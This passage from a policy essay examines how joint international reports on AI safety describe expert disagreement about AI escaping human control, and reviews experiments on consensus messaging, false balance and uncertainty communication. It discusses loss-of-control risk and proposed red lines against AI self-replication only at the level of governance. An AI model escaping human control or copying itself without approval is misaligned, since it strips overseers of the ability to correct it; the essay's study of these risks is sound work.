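Another way to write a joint text is to choose a subject people already agree on. In 2025 about a hundred researchers, including Americans and Chinese, drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for research on AI safety. They grouped the priorities under assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. The consensus is about what deserves study, so someone who puts the chance of losing control at one in a thousand can still agree that researchers should study how to prevent it.

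Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published in July 2026, includes a section on controlling and evaluating highly capable systems and a full chapter on societal resilience, the main policy goal of Narayanan and Kapoor. A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, including human oversight and "interruptibility", the ability to stop an agent while it is working. Most of these principles would appeal to people on both sides of the dispute.

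The organizers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023, choose both the participants and the subject. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" for AI development, including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity. The signatories included Bengio and Russell, along with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

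These statements come closer than any of the reports to expressing the belief on which shared-fate deterrence depends, because scientists from both countries describe a danger to everyone. They don't describe opposing camps, because a scientist who found loss of control implausible would have little reason to attend and could decline to sign. The statements are good evidence that some eminent Chinese scientists fear loss of control, but they can't show how common that fear is among Chinese scientists or whether the Chinese government shares it.

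Yao and Zhang are also senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, as is Narayanan. Advising on a report that describes disagreement is consistent with signing a statement that contains none, because the report covers opinion across the whole field, while the statement covers only the views of its signatories.

The table sets the main texts side by side.

| Date | Document | On likelihood | On what is agreed or found |
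|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bengio, interim report | Implausible, likely, or low-likelihood but severe | Existing systems pose no significant risk of loss of control |
| January 2025 | Bengio, first full report | Within several years: implausible, likely, or modest-likelihood but severe | Existing systems lack the necessary capabilities |
| 2025 | Singapore Consensus | A research agenda, with no estimate | Control is a research priority |
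| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues, second full report | Opinion varies greatly; two camps on extreme outcomes | Existing systems lack the necessary capabilities |
| 1 July 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, preliminary report | No scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions | Safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities |
| July 2026 | Singapore AISI, second Consensus | A research agenda | Control and societal resilience each have a chapter |
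| 21 September 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, brief | No probability or timing; two camps on extreme outcomes | Stopping one incident doesn't show that people will keep control |

### How the drafting rules shape the wording

The independent experts who write the *International AI Safety Report* have full discretion over its content, and Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for it. Governments nominate people to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but no government can strike out a sentence, so the writers can include both the view that loss of control is likely and the view that it is implausible. The disadvantage is that when they report a consensus, they can't claim that any government has accepted it, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line.

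The advisory panel had a larger role at first. For the interim report, the chair and secretariat tried to reach consensus among the nominees on the content, and any nominee who still disagreed could have an objection printed at the back. Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, so policymakers would take less notice. He also asked for more on AI's effects on society and human rights. The Chinese and American nominees recorded no objections, which is weak evidence that they accepted the passage on loss of control, because recording an objection was optional.

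The 2025 and 2026 editions have no such annex. Bengio and colleagues state that the 2026 advisory panel "provided technical feedback only", and that the writers considered this feedback and used it where appropriate. This protects the science from political bargaining, but a government that privately thought the passage on loss of control was alarmist had no formal place to say so. Its rivals therefore cannot tell from its silence whether it agreed.

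The disclaimer has softened too. The first two editions said that the report "does not represent" the views of the chair, the contributors or the supporting governments, and the third says that it "does not necessarily represent" them. Bengio, the chair responsible for the text, has publicly warned about losing control of AI but keeps his own opinion separate from the report.

The UN panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus, and one of its co-chairs has said that its findings needed broad consensus. In practice these two requirements conflict. Forty people who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can still agree that no reliable estimate exists and that nobody can guarantee an AI agent will obey. This may be why so many of the panel's firmest statements are about what nobody knows or can guarantee.

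UN officials neither review nor approve the panel's findings, and its members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's brief attributes the two opposing views only to "experts", so governments can't tell how the members themselves are divided. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that disagreement among forty experts from many disciplines is "not a defect to be managed away" and that the panel should present it prominently. It also criticizes the panel for relying heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about capabilities while warning against developers assessing their own systems.

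Publishing how a scientific panel's members divide would tell governments more, but it could also lead them to treat the panel as a voting body. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need advice that takes account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. He argues that a body will lose its authority if it fails to balance the two.

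The panel's remit is also limited to the "non-military domain", so it can study an accident at a company but not the systems that rival armed forces might be most reluctant to give up.

### American and Chinese backing

For the first two reports, China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as an adviser, and the United States nominated Saif Khan of its Department of Commerce. China nominated an adviser again for the 2026 edition, but the United States withheld its support. American academics stayed on as writers and advisers, so the report mainly lost political backing. In 2025, a US official had at least read a draft that described loss of control as a possibility some experts took seriously.

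Both countries have taken part in the series, but it was never a joint American and Chinese project. Britain's AI Security Institute houses part of the secretariat. Ministers from Britain, South Korea, France and India have written forewords to the three editions, and no American or Chinese minister has. Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then let them review later drafts. The Chinese developer Zhipu was among the reviewers in 2025. The 2026 list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no Chinese company.

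The United States opposed the UN panel more openly. In the General Assembly, it voted against the panel's 40 members. The vote is weak evidence of what American leaders believe, because a government could reject the UN's involvement in AI while privately fearing what the panel describes. But a vote in favour would have been useful evidence for a Chinese official trying to work out what those leaders believe.

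António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the launch of the preliminary report that it was going to every government that morning, according to a UN transcript. The US and Chinese governments therefore each know that the other has received it. This doesn't establish common knowledge of a danger, since either government could have dismissed the report.

Some governments have gone further than the scientists. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control" on the day the panel published its September brief. The presidency of Finland and the prime minister's office in Norway led the effort. The signatories also called on states to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when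 AI reached certain levels of capability. States could adopt the declaration without agreeing on whether AI is likely to escape human control, the question that divides the experts.

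## The case that open disagreement weakens restraint

Restraint is harder for a government than signing a declaration, because it means giving up a step that a rival may then take. A leader who chooses restraint has to defend it to legislators, generals and allies, and a joint report that describes two opposing camps of experts does little to help the leader make that case.

### How the argument works

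A leader who wants to press on can cite whichever expert supports that choice. For example, a president might hear that a rival is six months from a system more powerful than any at home. If his science adviser objected that Bengio and Hinton warn of losing control, the president could truthfully reply that LeCun disagrees with them and that the scientific report on his desk includes both views. If the report had recorded a consensus that the planned system was dangerous, he would have had to claim that he knew better than nearly every qualified scientist. He could still have gone ahead, but it would have hurt him more politically.

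Disagreement can also mislead an official who doesn't want to race. The joint reports don't give the number of experts in each camp, so an official who reads two descriptions of similar length may well assume the camps are similar in size. If nine experts in ten held one view, that official would mistake the remaining tenth for half.

Even a leader who fears loss of control can't be sure that a rival leader who has read the same expert report fears it too. If the experts disagree, a reasonable person might not be worried by the report, so the leader has to plan for a rival who isn't. Agreement among the experts wouldn't prove that the rival was afraid, but it would make indifference less likely.

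No single remedy would solve all of these problems. Exact counts of the experts on each side would help an official who assumes they are evenly split, but a president looking for a justification could still quote the minority.

Researchers have tested parts of this argument. Most of their experiments concern climate change, and nearly all of them sampled the public.

### What a little dissent does

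Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, ran a survey experiment on 1,000 Americans that varied how certain the science appeared. Even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that an environmental problem existed and reduced their support for addressing it. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate. Aklin and Urpelainen infer that the public assumes scientists agree almost completely unless told otherwise. They conclude that a stronger consensus won't increase support until the sceptics are almost silent.

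If the same is true of AI, a joint report that mentions dissent loses support even when there are few dissenters, and reporting that their number has shrunk wins little of it back. But people may not start from the same assumption about AI, since some of its most famous scientists have argued about the danger in public for years.

A larger experiment found weaker effects. In *“Counting votes” in public responses to scientific disputes*, 2,600 Americans read a mock article about one of eight disputes, on subjects such as dietary salt and dark matter. The article described one of 13 splits in expert opinion, from unanimity on one side through an even division to unanimity on the other. The split had a small, indirect effect on how much agreement people perceived, and even less effect on their attitudes to the topic or to science. Dissent probably lowers support, but a few sceptics may not always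 have the effect that Aklin and Urpelainen found.

### Two camps without numbers

Media critics use the term "false balance" for coverage that gives two sides equal space when experts overwhelmingly favour one. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether telling readers how many experts are on each side is enough to remedy it.

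In three experiments, he showed people how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and asked them to estimate the film's overall score on a review website. Critics largely agreed that five of the films were good and were divided or lukewarm about the others. Some participants also read excerpts from each film's most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such. These participants distinguished the good films from the mediocre ones less clearly in their estimates, even though they saw the same counts as everyone else.

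Researchers often report such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 in Koehler's first two film experiments and 0.59 in the third, which made participants rate each excerpt so that they couldn't skip it. Each experiment had between 184 and 281 participants after Koehler excluded those who weren't paying attention or whose ratings barely distinguished the two kinds of film.

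Koehler then ran an experiment about economics, with a final sample of 393. Each participant saw one statement and the percentages of a panel of leading American economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. On one statement, that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed. On another, about whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, the economists split 38% to 36%. Adding one comment from each side made participants perceive less agreement when the economists nearly all agreed, but made little difference when they were divided.

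People who read the opposing comments were also less likely to think that the near-unanimous panels agreed enough to guide government policy. This is the closest that any of these experiments comes to the situation of an official who reads a joint report. The effect was modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in people's answers. People also rated the case for using expert opinion to guide policy higher when the expert who agreed with the statement came first (3.25 out of 5 on average) than when the dissenter came first (2.87).

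The joint reports give no counts of the experts on each side, so their readers have less help than Koehler's did. But Koehler's results are a reason to criticize the reports only if experts on loss of control largely agree. If those experts are as divided as the economists were over the minimum wage, a report that lists both views gives roughly the right impression.

False balance can favour either side. If the experts who find human extinction plausible are the minority, a report that gives both sides equal weight exaggerates support for their view and might encourage restraint. The argument that such reports weaken restraint therefore depends on the sceptics being the minority.

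News coverage of AI also sets one expert's warning beside another's scepticism. TVW's short summary of a programme on frontier AI did this with Scher and LeCun. The summary included Scher's recollection of a survey in which the median AI researcher gave about a 10% chance that the technology would kill everyone, but a median doesn't show how many researchers agree with LeCun.

### From perceived consensus to support for action

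The argument also depends on people acting on what they think the experts believe. In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) propose that perceived agreement among scientists is a "gateway" to other beliefs. Learning that scientists agree makes people surer that climate change is happening, that humans cause it and that it is worrying, which in turn makes them more willing to support action.

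In a survey experiment with 1,104 Americans, most participants read some version of the message that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. The message raised people's estimates of the scientific consensus by 12.8 percentage points compared with a control group. Support for public action rose by 1.69 points on a 100-point scale between the start and end of the survey.

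In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), Kahan reanalysed the data and found that this last figure combined people who had read the message with a control group who had not. When he compared the two groups after the message, they differed by 2.5 points in support for action (p = 0.28) and by 1.3 points in belief in climate change. Neither difference was statistically significant. Kahan also describes an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which a consensus message changed people's beliefs but not their support for climate policy, and the change in belief had faded six months later.

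Van der Linden and colleagues replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message had directly influenced key beliefs and, through them, indirectly raised support for action. They reported the same pattern in *The gateway belief model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans. The larger sample makes the pattern more credible, but an indirect effect is weaker evidence than a difference between the groups. The experimenters randomized only who read the message, so people who became more worried may have supported action for other reasons.

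The broadest test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024), recruited 10,527 people. The message that 97% of climate scientists agree had a substantial effect on how much scientific agreement people perceived (*d* = 0.47). It had much smaller effects on belief in climate change (0.06), belief in its human causes (0.10) and worry (0.05). The effect on support for public action was 0.02, and the data slightly favoured there being no direct effect.

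Another group also read that 88% of climate scientists considered climate change a crisis. They were no more worried or supportive of action than people who read only the 97% message. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that people had already estimated the 88% figure fairly accurately, or that 88% is not enough agreement to convince them. If the second explanation is right, a joint report on AI would need near-unanimity to have much effect.

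The Chinese participants initially estimated the consensus at 76% on average, compared with 88% for the Americans. These were convenience samples recruited largely through social media, so they can't represent the two countries. But the results show that audiences can begin with different ideas of what the same scientists believe, which makes it harder for each side to predict how the other will interpret a report.

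Telling participants in 27 countries about the 97% scientific consensus on climate change hardly changed their support for climate policy. They already believed on average that 85% of scientists agreed, so the message had limited room to change their views. The lack of a consensus on AI may likewise have little effect on support, though Aklin and Urpelainen's experiment suggests that learning that experts are divided could reduce support more than learning that they agree increases it.

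Consensus messages may also work better on some subjects than on others. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, the effect on public support was 0.44, far larger than for climate policy, although the control group had only 43 people. Vaccination protects people fairly soon, whereas a state that exercises restraint gives up a possible advantage for a benefit it may never see. In that respect, restraint is more like climate policy.

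### Organised doubt

People with an interest in avoiding limits have often tried to make scientists look more divided than they were. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how American tobacco companies responded to strong evidence that smoking caused cancer by funding research and publicity that made the question seem open. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. A handful of scientists, some with links to the industry, later helped cast doubt on the evidence about acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming.

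Opponents of climate laws used the same approach, according to *Support for climate policy and societal action are linked to perceptions* (Ding, Maibach and colleagues, 2011). In the paper's survey, Americans who believed that scientists disagreed about global warming tended to be less certain that it was happening and less supportive of climate policy. This is only a correlation, and disliking the policies may have led some people to believe that scientists disagreed.

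The Heartland Institute, a free-market group, mailed the booklet *Why Scientists Disagree About Global Warming* to as many as 200,000 American schoolteachers. DeSmog, a site that campaigns against climate denial, reports in *Heartland Institute’s Survey Actually Supports the 97% Climate Science Consensus* (2022) that most science teachers put it in the recycling. Even when a mailing fails, such campaigns can do harm by turning the science into a partisan issue. In *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change*, Bolsen and Druckman surveyed 1,329 Americans and found that politicisation weakened the effect of a consensus statement on nearly all partisans.

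The same tactic would be easier to use against limits on AI. The tobacco companies had to make a nearly settled question look open, but experts do disagree about AI loss of control, so a lobbyist can quote LeCun and the latest joint report without misrepresenting anyone.

The comparison with the tobacco industry can mislead, because the sceptics about loss of control were not hired to create a controversy. Narayanan, Kapoor and Mitchell have set out their reasons in detail, and experts who fear loss of control take them seriously. Commercial interest doesn't divide the two camps neatly either. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for slower development. A claim deserves checking when someone gains from it, but the tobacco industry's methods are not evidence about whether AI systems can escape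 control.

### What officials do with expert evidence

Officials might respond differently from the public because they have advisers, more time than most voters to study a question, and responsibility for the result.

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave US state and local policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. The policymakers moved their beliefs and preferences towards the evidence, whether it favoured Republicans or Democrats. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran Lee's published code and got nearly identical results, which supports his calculations but doesn't test a new group of officials. A more recent experiment with local officials, described in Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, also found that strong evidence could shift their attitudes.

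This gives the argument some support, because if officials respond to settled findings, experts who can't offer them lose a source of influence. But Lee didn't compare settled findings with disputed ones, so his experiment can't show how much influence the experts lose. A state legislator considering a local policy also has no foreign rival who might exploit a mistake.

An experiment at the 2015 Paris climate conference came closer to international bargaining. For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Tavoni and colleagues (2017) individually interviewed 217 policymakers representing more than 100 countries. More than half were climate negotiators, and eight were heads of delegation. The researchers asked them how likely they thought various temperature rises were by 2100, then tested their responses to climate models' forecasts.

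The policymakers revised their expectations towards the forecasts less than a comparison group of European MBA students who had started with similar expectations. The policymakers revised theirs more when they saw the individual models' estimates as well as the statistical range, but the format made no difference to the students.

Seeing where the models differed made the policymakers more responsive, which counts against a simple version of the argument that open disagreement weakens restraint. It probably matters that the models disagreed over numerical forecasts of warming, because officials can judge a risk much more easily from a range of forecasts than from two opposing camps that give no numbers.

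It is harder to test whether leaders cite the experts who suit them, but the political scientist Merkley found a similar pattern in the American media. When Republican elites resist the expert consensus on an issue, Democratic-leaning outlets are more likely than Republican-leaning ones to stress arguments that support the consensus, and the reverse is true when Democratic elites resist it. Politicians may well be just as selective about the experts they cite.

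Few documented cases seem to exist of officials citing expert disagreement to reject limits on AI. In one partial example, Nancy Pelosi, a former speaker of the US House of Representatives, opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. The California bill would have required safety precautions for the most powerful models. Bengio and Hinton backed it, but Pelosi cited criticism from Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist. Li was mainly concerned about harm to academic research and open models, so Pelosi chose an expert who supported her position but did not rely on the dispute over loss of control.

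Recent American refusals have rested instead on competition with China. Donald Trump, House speaker Mike Johnson and Senator Ted Cruz all make that argument in the remarks that CBS News quotes, and none of them mentions a sceptical scientist. They may rely on the sceptics in private. But a leader who can point to a rival doesn't also need to cite sceptics such as LeCun, and a unanimous report might not have changed what any of the three said.

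None of these experiments tests whether disagreement makes one leader doubt what another believes. The available evidence is more about distrust of motives than doubts about the science. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that China's government sees calls to slow AI development as an American attempt "to assert its technological dominance". Agreement among scientists would do little to remove that suspicion, and could strengthen it if most of the scientists making the case were American.

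### Weighted statements and narrower claims

Someone who accepts the argument can still want the reports to include the sceptics. The reports could say how many experts hold each view. Myers, Maibach and colleagues found in an experiment that American adults gave higher estimates of the agreement among climate scientists when a statement expressed it as a number than when it did not. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which a statement emphasising the broader consensus reduced the weight that readers gave to climate change deniers. Koehler's participants were still influenced by the opposing comments after seeing exact figures, so numbers would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

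For AI, the writers would have to decide who counts as an expert and which proposition to ask about, then publish the result even if it favoured the sceptics. A report that 45% of qualified researchers thought loss of control implausible would be more informative than the present wording, but it might also do more to discourage restraint.

The other approach is to lead with a narrower claim that nearly every expert accepts. The UN panel came close to this when it said science cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. A president would struggle to find a prominent researcher who offers that guarantee. Each government could also be more confident that the other had heard the same thing from its own scientists.

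A narrower claim supports less restraint, however. Both governments could accept that nobody can guarantee an agent's obedience and still build more powerful agents. That claim might justify keeping AI away from nuclear weapons or requiring tests before release. To justify giving up a whole generation of systems, a government would need to believe the danger was both likely and severe, and experts disagree about that.

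The search for agreement could also hide real doubt. An article in Skeptic contrasts two ways scientists can reach a consensus. They may do good work and check it rigorously, in which case a fair-minded outsider who examined the evidence would be confident too. Or they may vet each other's work selectively and ostracise dissenters, which would leave the same outsider uncertain at best. Most people never examine the evidence, so the two kinds of consensus look the same to them.

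If a panel pressed its sceptics to sign a common statement, governments would find it harder to tell these cases apart. An official in Beijing who learned of the pressure would have good reason to discount the statement, and might wonder what else the scientists had agreed to leave out. The sceptics might also be right, in which case both states would have given up useful technology because of a danger their own experts privately doubted.

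## The case that honest reporting of disagreement supports restraint

Officials in Beijing might trust a statement that admitted scientists' differences, even if they would discount one whose organisers had pressed sceptics to sign it. Suppose a joint report claimed that nearly all experts expect people to lose control of advanced AI. Chinese computer scientists would know from their own colleagues that this was false, and would probably tell their ministry to distrust the rest of the report too. A report that described both camps would not give them that reason to object. If American scientists also accepted it as fair, the two governments would at least share an account of the danger, including how unsure experts are about it.

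A report that hides dissent is also easy to discredit. LeCun could undermine a claimed consensus in a single interview, and a government that had given up a weapon or a lead because of that consensus would have to justify its decision. If the government had known LeCun's view from the start, it would learn nothing new from the interview.

People who favour candour also argue that restraint is possible without agreement about how likely the danger is. If the harm would be severe enough, a leader can decide to guard against a catastrophe that some serious experts expect, even though others think it will never happen.

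### What admitting uncertainty does to trust

Scientists and officials often worry that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in Britain with four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read either a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The range did not significantly reduce trust in the figure or in the people who wrote the report. The vague sentence reduced both, but it reduced trust in the figure (*d* = 0.75) much more than trust in the writers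 (*d* = 0.28).

When van der Bles and colleagues pooled the four online experiments, a numerical range lowered trust in the figure slightly (0.15) and had almost no effect on trust in the source (0.03). Vague wording lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 and trust in the source by 0.21. One experiment used statistics on migration, a subject that divides the British public, and people's views on migration did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers of a live article answered questions about it. Those told that the unemployment rate was 3.9% but could be between 3.7% and 4.1% showed no significant loss of trust in the figure or the statisticians.

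Later studies had similar results. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics and found that giving a numerical range might slightly lower trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies showed no detectable effect in either direction.

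Admitting uncertainty therefore seems to reduce trust in a source very little, but it doesn't seem to increase it either. This weakens the claim that a rival will trust a joint report *more* because it admits doubt. The experiments by van der Bles and colleagues also concern measured quantities, such as the number of unemployed people. Expert disagreement over whether people will lose control of AI is a different kind of uncertainty, and the joint reports describe it in words, the format that did worse in those experiments.

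### Disagreement does more harm than other uncertainty

In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice (2020) distinguish disagreement among experts, which they call consensus uncertainty, from other kinds of uncertainty. Scientists express these other kinds when they give a range or a probability, admit a gap in the research, or point out that all scientific knowledge may change. The review examined 8,000 search results and found 48 publications that met its criteria. These publications reported 68 experiments on 38,947 people, each comparing a message that expressed uncertainty with one that did not.

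Ranges and probabilities had positive effects or none. Admitting a gap in knowledge sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Disagreement among experts accounted for most of the negative effects, and Gustafson and Rice found no case in which it had a positive effect overall. One of several reasons they suggest applies directly to AI. When experts disagree, people learn that some of them think the claim is wrong, whereas a range shows only that an estimate is imprecise.

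This is the best evidence against the case for candour, because an honest report on loss of control has to include disagreement. The size of the harm is less clear. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 43 articles and found that expert disagreement made people's attitudes only slightly less favourable (*d* = −0.12) and had no significant effect on credibility. Ranges and other technical uncertainty had a similar effect on attitudes (*d* = −0.15), though this estimate came from only three studies.

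Some of the negative effects in Gustafson and Rice's review are also signs that people understood the message. They list 17 publications in which disagreement had a negative effect, including Koehler's work on economists. In five of them, the only negative effect was that people thought scientists were less certain, which is an accurate conclusion if the scientists really do disagree.

Rival governments are also unusually suspicious readers, who may react differently to agreement among experts. Gustafson and Rice cite Aklin and Urpelainen's research on environmental policy, which found that greater expert agreement raised support for the policy only among people who already trusted scientists. It lowered support among people who did not, possibly because it confirmed their suspicion that the scientists were colluding. An American official who suspects that China is using safety talks to slow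 American companies might react to a near-unanimous report in the same way, and so might a Chinese official with the opposite suspicion. But the finding concerns members of the public, and nobody in these studies was judging a text that a rival state had helped to write.

Most of the experiments in the review also stop after one message, so they don't measure what happens when a dissenter speaks later. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. They gave 328 British adults either a certain or an openly uncertain government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, then gave everyone conflicting information. People who had read the certain announcement lost more trust in the government, and their intention to get vaccinated fell further (*d* = 0.34). This supports the claim that an overconfident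 statement does damage once someone contradicts it. Sceptics would certainly contradict an overconfident statement about loss of control, since they already publish their views.

The effect of leaving out expert disagreement depends on the audience and on how long the report must remain credible. If a government wants to persuade a public that trusts scientists, and it expects no one to contradict the report, leaving out the disagreement would probably work better. Neither Washington nor Beijing can assume that the other will trust its scientists or leave its claims unchallenged.

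### What a drive for consensus leaves out

Pressure for consensus can also remove the most alarming possibilities from a report. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) made this criticism of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They credited its early consensus with helping bring about the first climate treaties. But they argued that by 2007 governments needed a full account of the uncertainty more than further agreement, because consensus reports drew attention to the expected outcome and away from extreme ones.

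Their main example was ice, and Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, which reprints much of the article, gives the details. The IPCC's fourth assessment, published in 2007, projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. This range left out the possibility that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would start losing ice much faster, because the computer models could not represent how that would happen. Yet in early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf, on the Antarctic Peninsula, had broken up in about five weeks, and the glaciers behind it then flowed faster into the sea. West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres.

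The third assessment's summary for policymakers gave a number for what West Antarctica might contribute to sea level after 2100. Scientists then learned that their models of the ice sheet were inadequate, and the fourth assessment's summary did not mention it. The projected range of sea level rise for this century also narrowed, with a lower maximum. A minister who compared the two summaries would have thought that scientists had become more confident and less worried about sea level, when they had actually learned that they understood the ice less well than they had thought.

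Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the IPCC had other ways to handle the problem, such as asking individual experts for their own estimates and publishing the spread. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) made a related complaint about the IPCC's work on sea level, arguing that caution is normally a virtue in science but that excessive caution about ice sheets could lock in future disasters.

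Other scientists disputed this account in a letter to *Science*, summarised in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). The letter called several of Oppenheimer's statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. Oppenheimer and colleagues acknowledged that the summary mentioned a possible larger contribution from ice sheets, and that the full chapters described the models' limits. Their complaint was that busy readers would remember the range rather than these caveats.

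The *International AI Safety Report* has found that experts agree most firmly about loss of control when the claim is that existing systems lack the capabilities for it. If the report included only what nearly all its writers accepted, a president would read that claim and might never learn that some of the writers take the risk of human extinction seriously. People who fear loss of control therefore have their own reason to want the report to include the disagreement, even though doing so also gives space to the sceptics.

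### When agreement is evidence

A scientific consensus is useful to a government only if the experts agree because the evidence supports their view. They might also agree because they share a funder, learned from the same teachers, or wanted to finish a negotiation. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* surveys what philosophers have said about telling these reasons apart.

The mathematics behind trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher. Suppose 99 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and each makes up their own mind. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose they belong to three equal groups, and everyone in a group repeats the opinion of one teacher, who also has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right only about 65% of the time,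 because there are only three independent opinions, though someone counting names would still find 99.

The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argues that shared knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus when the group is large, nobody has coerced it, and its members have nothing else in common that could explain their agreement. Miller is stricter because he thinks people can agree by accident. For example, the leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree on basic doctrine but all reject homosexuality, which doesn't show that they are right. He requires that the experts mean the same thing by the same words, that the evidence come from several different methods, and that the people who agree be socially diverse. He says that even strong-looking studies finding that passive smoking doesn't cause cancer would deserve suspicion if tobacco companies had paid for all of them.

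An agreement between American and Chinese scientists that AI could escape human control would pass part of this test unusually well, because the two groups work for rivals and their agreement would be hard to explain by national interest. But the organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety chose who attended, so the statements signed there are better evidence that scientists in both countries share the fear than that it is correct. Agreement on loss of control would also fail Miller's condition that the parties mean the same thing by their terms, as long as some documents define loss of control as nearly impossible to reverse and others do not.

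Agreement can come from negotiation as well as from the choice of whom to invite. Miller describes the philosopher John Beatty's argument that experts may hide their disagreements to protect their reputations or the public's trust in science. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*, the IPCC sometimes left out hotly debated items to get its main points across. What remains can be true, but readers can't tell whether the writers left something out because it was wrong or because they couldn't agree on it.

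Some philosophers doubt that science should aim for consensus. Solomon (2001), in *Consensus in Science*, argues that science has often progressed without it, so agreement has no special status as a sign of truth. In later work that Miller describes, she criticised the conferences that the US National Institutes of Health held to produce consensus statements on medicine, arguing that a statement is premature when the evidence is too thin and unnecessary when it is already clear. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that such meetings can still help with questions between science and policy that ordinary research doesn't answer. Loss of control looks like a case where Solomon would find the evidence too thin for a consensus statement, but also like the kind of question that Kosolosky and Van Bouwel think such meetings can help with.

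Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that a lack of unanimity is not a good reason to doubt a group of scientists, and that demanding unanimity makes scientists deliberate worse and hide more of their disagreement. In their view, a conclusion deserves authority because of the quality of the deliberation behind it, and deliberation improves when there is a minority that the others cannot dismiss. Everyone should agree that the group argued the question properly, so that its conclusion can stand as the group's view even though some members think it is false.

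For a joint report on AI, this might mean a sceptic signing a statement that most of the panel considers loss of control a serious possibility, that she does not, and that the panel heard and answered her arguments. An official in Beijing or Washington could learn more from that than from a list of the two camps, because the official would know which way the panel leaned and that even the member with most reason to complain thought the process fair. Miller says the proposal's realistic prospects remain to be seen. A panel would also have to decide which dissenters count, because an industry can fund dissent, as tobacco companies did. On Miller's account, the panel could set aside dissent that money explains better than evidence does, which would exclude a hired lobbyist but not LeCun, Mitchell or Narayanan.

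### The ozone treaties

The protection of the ozone layer is the best historical example of restraint without scientific agreement. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed the damage.

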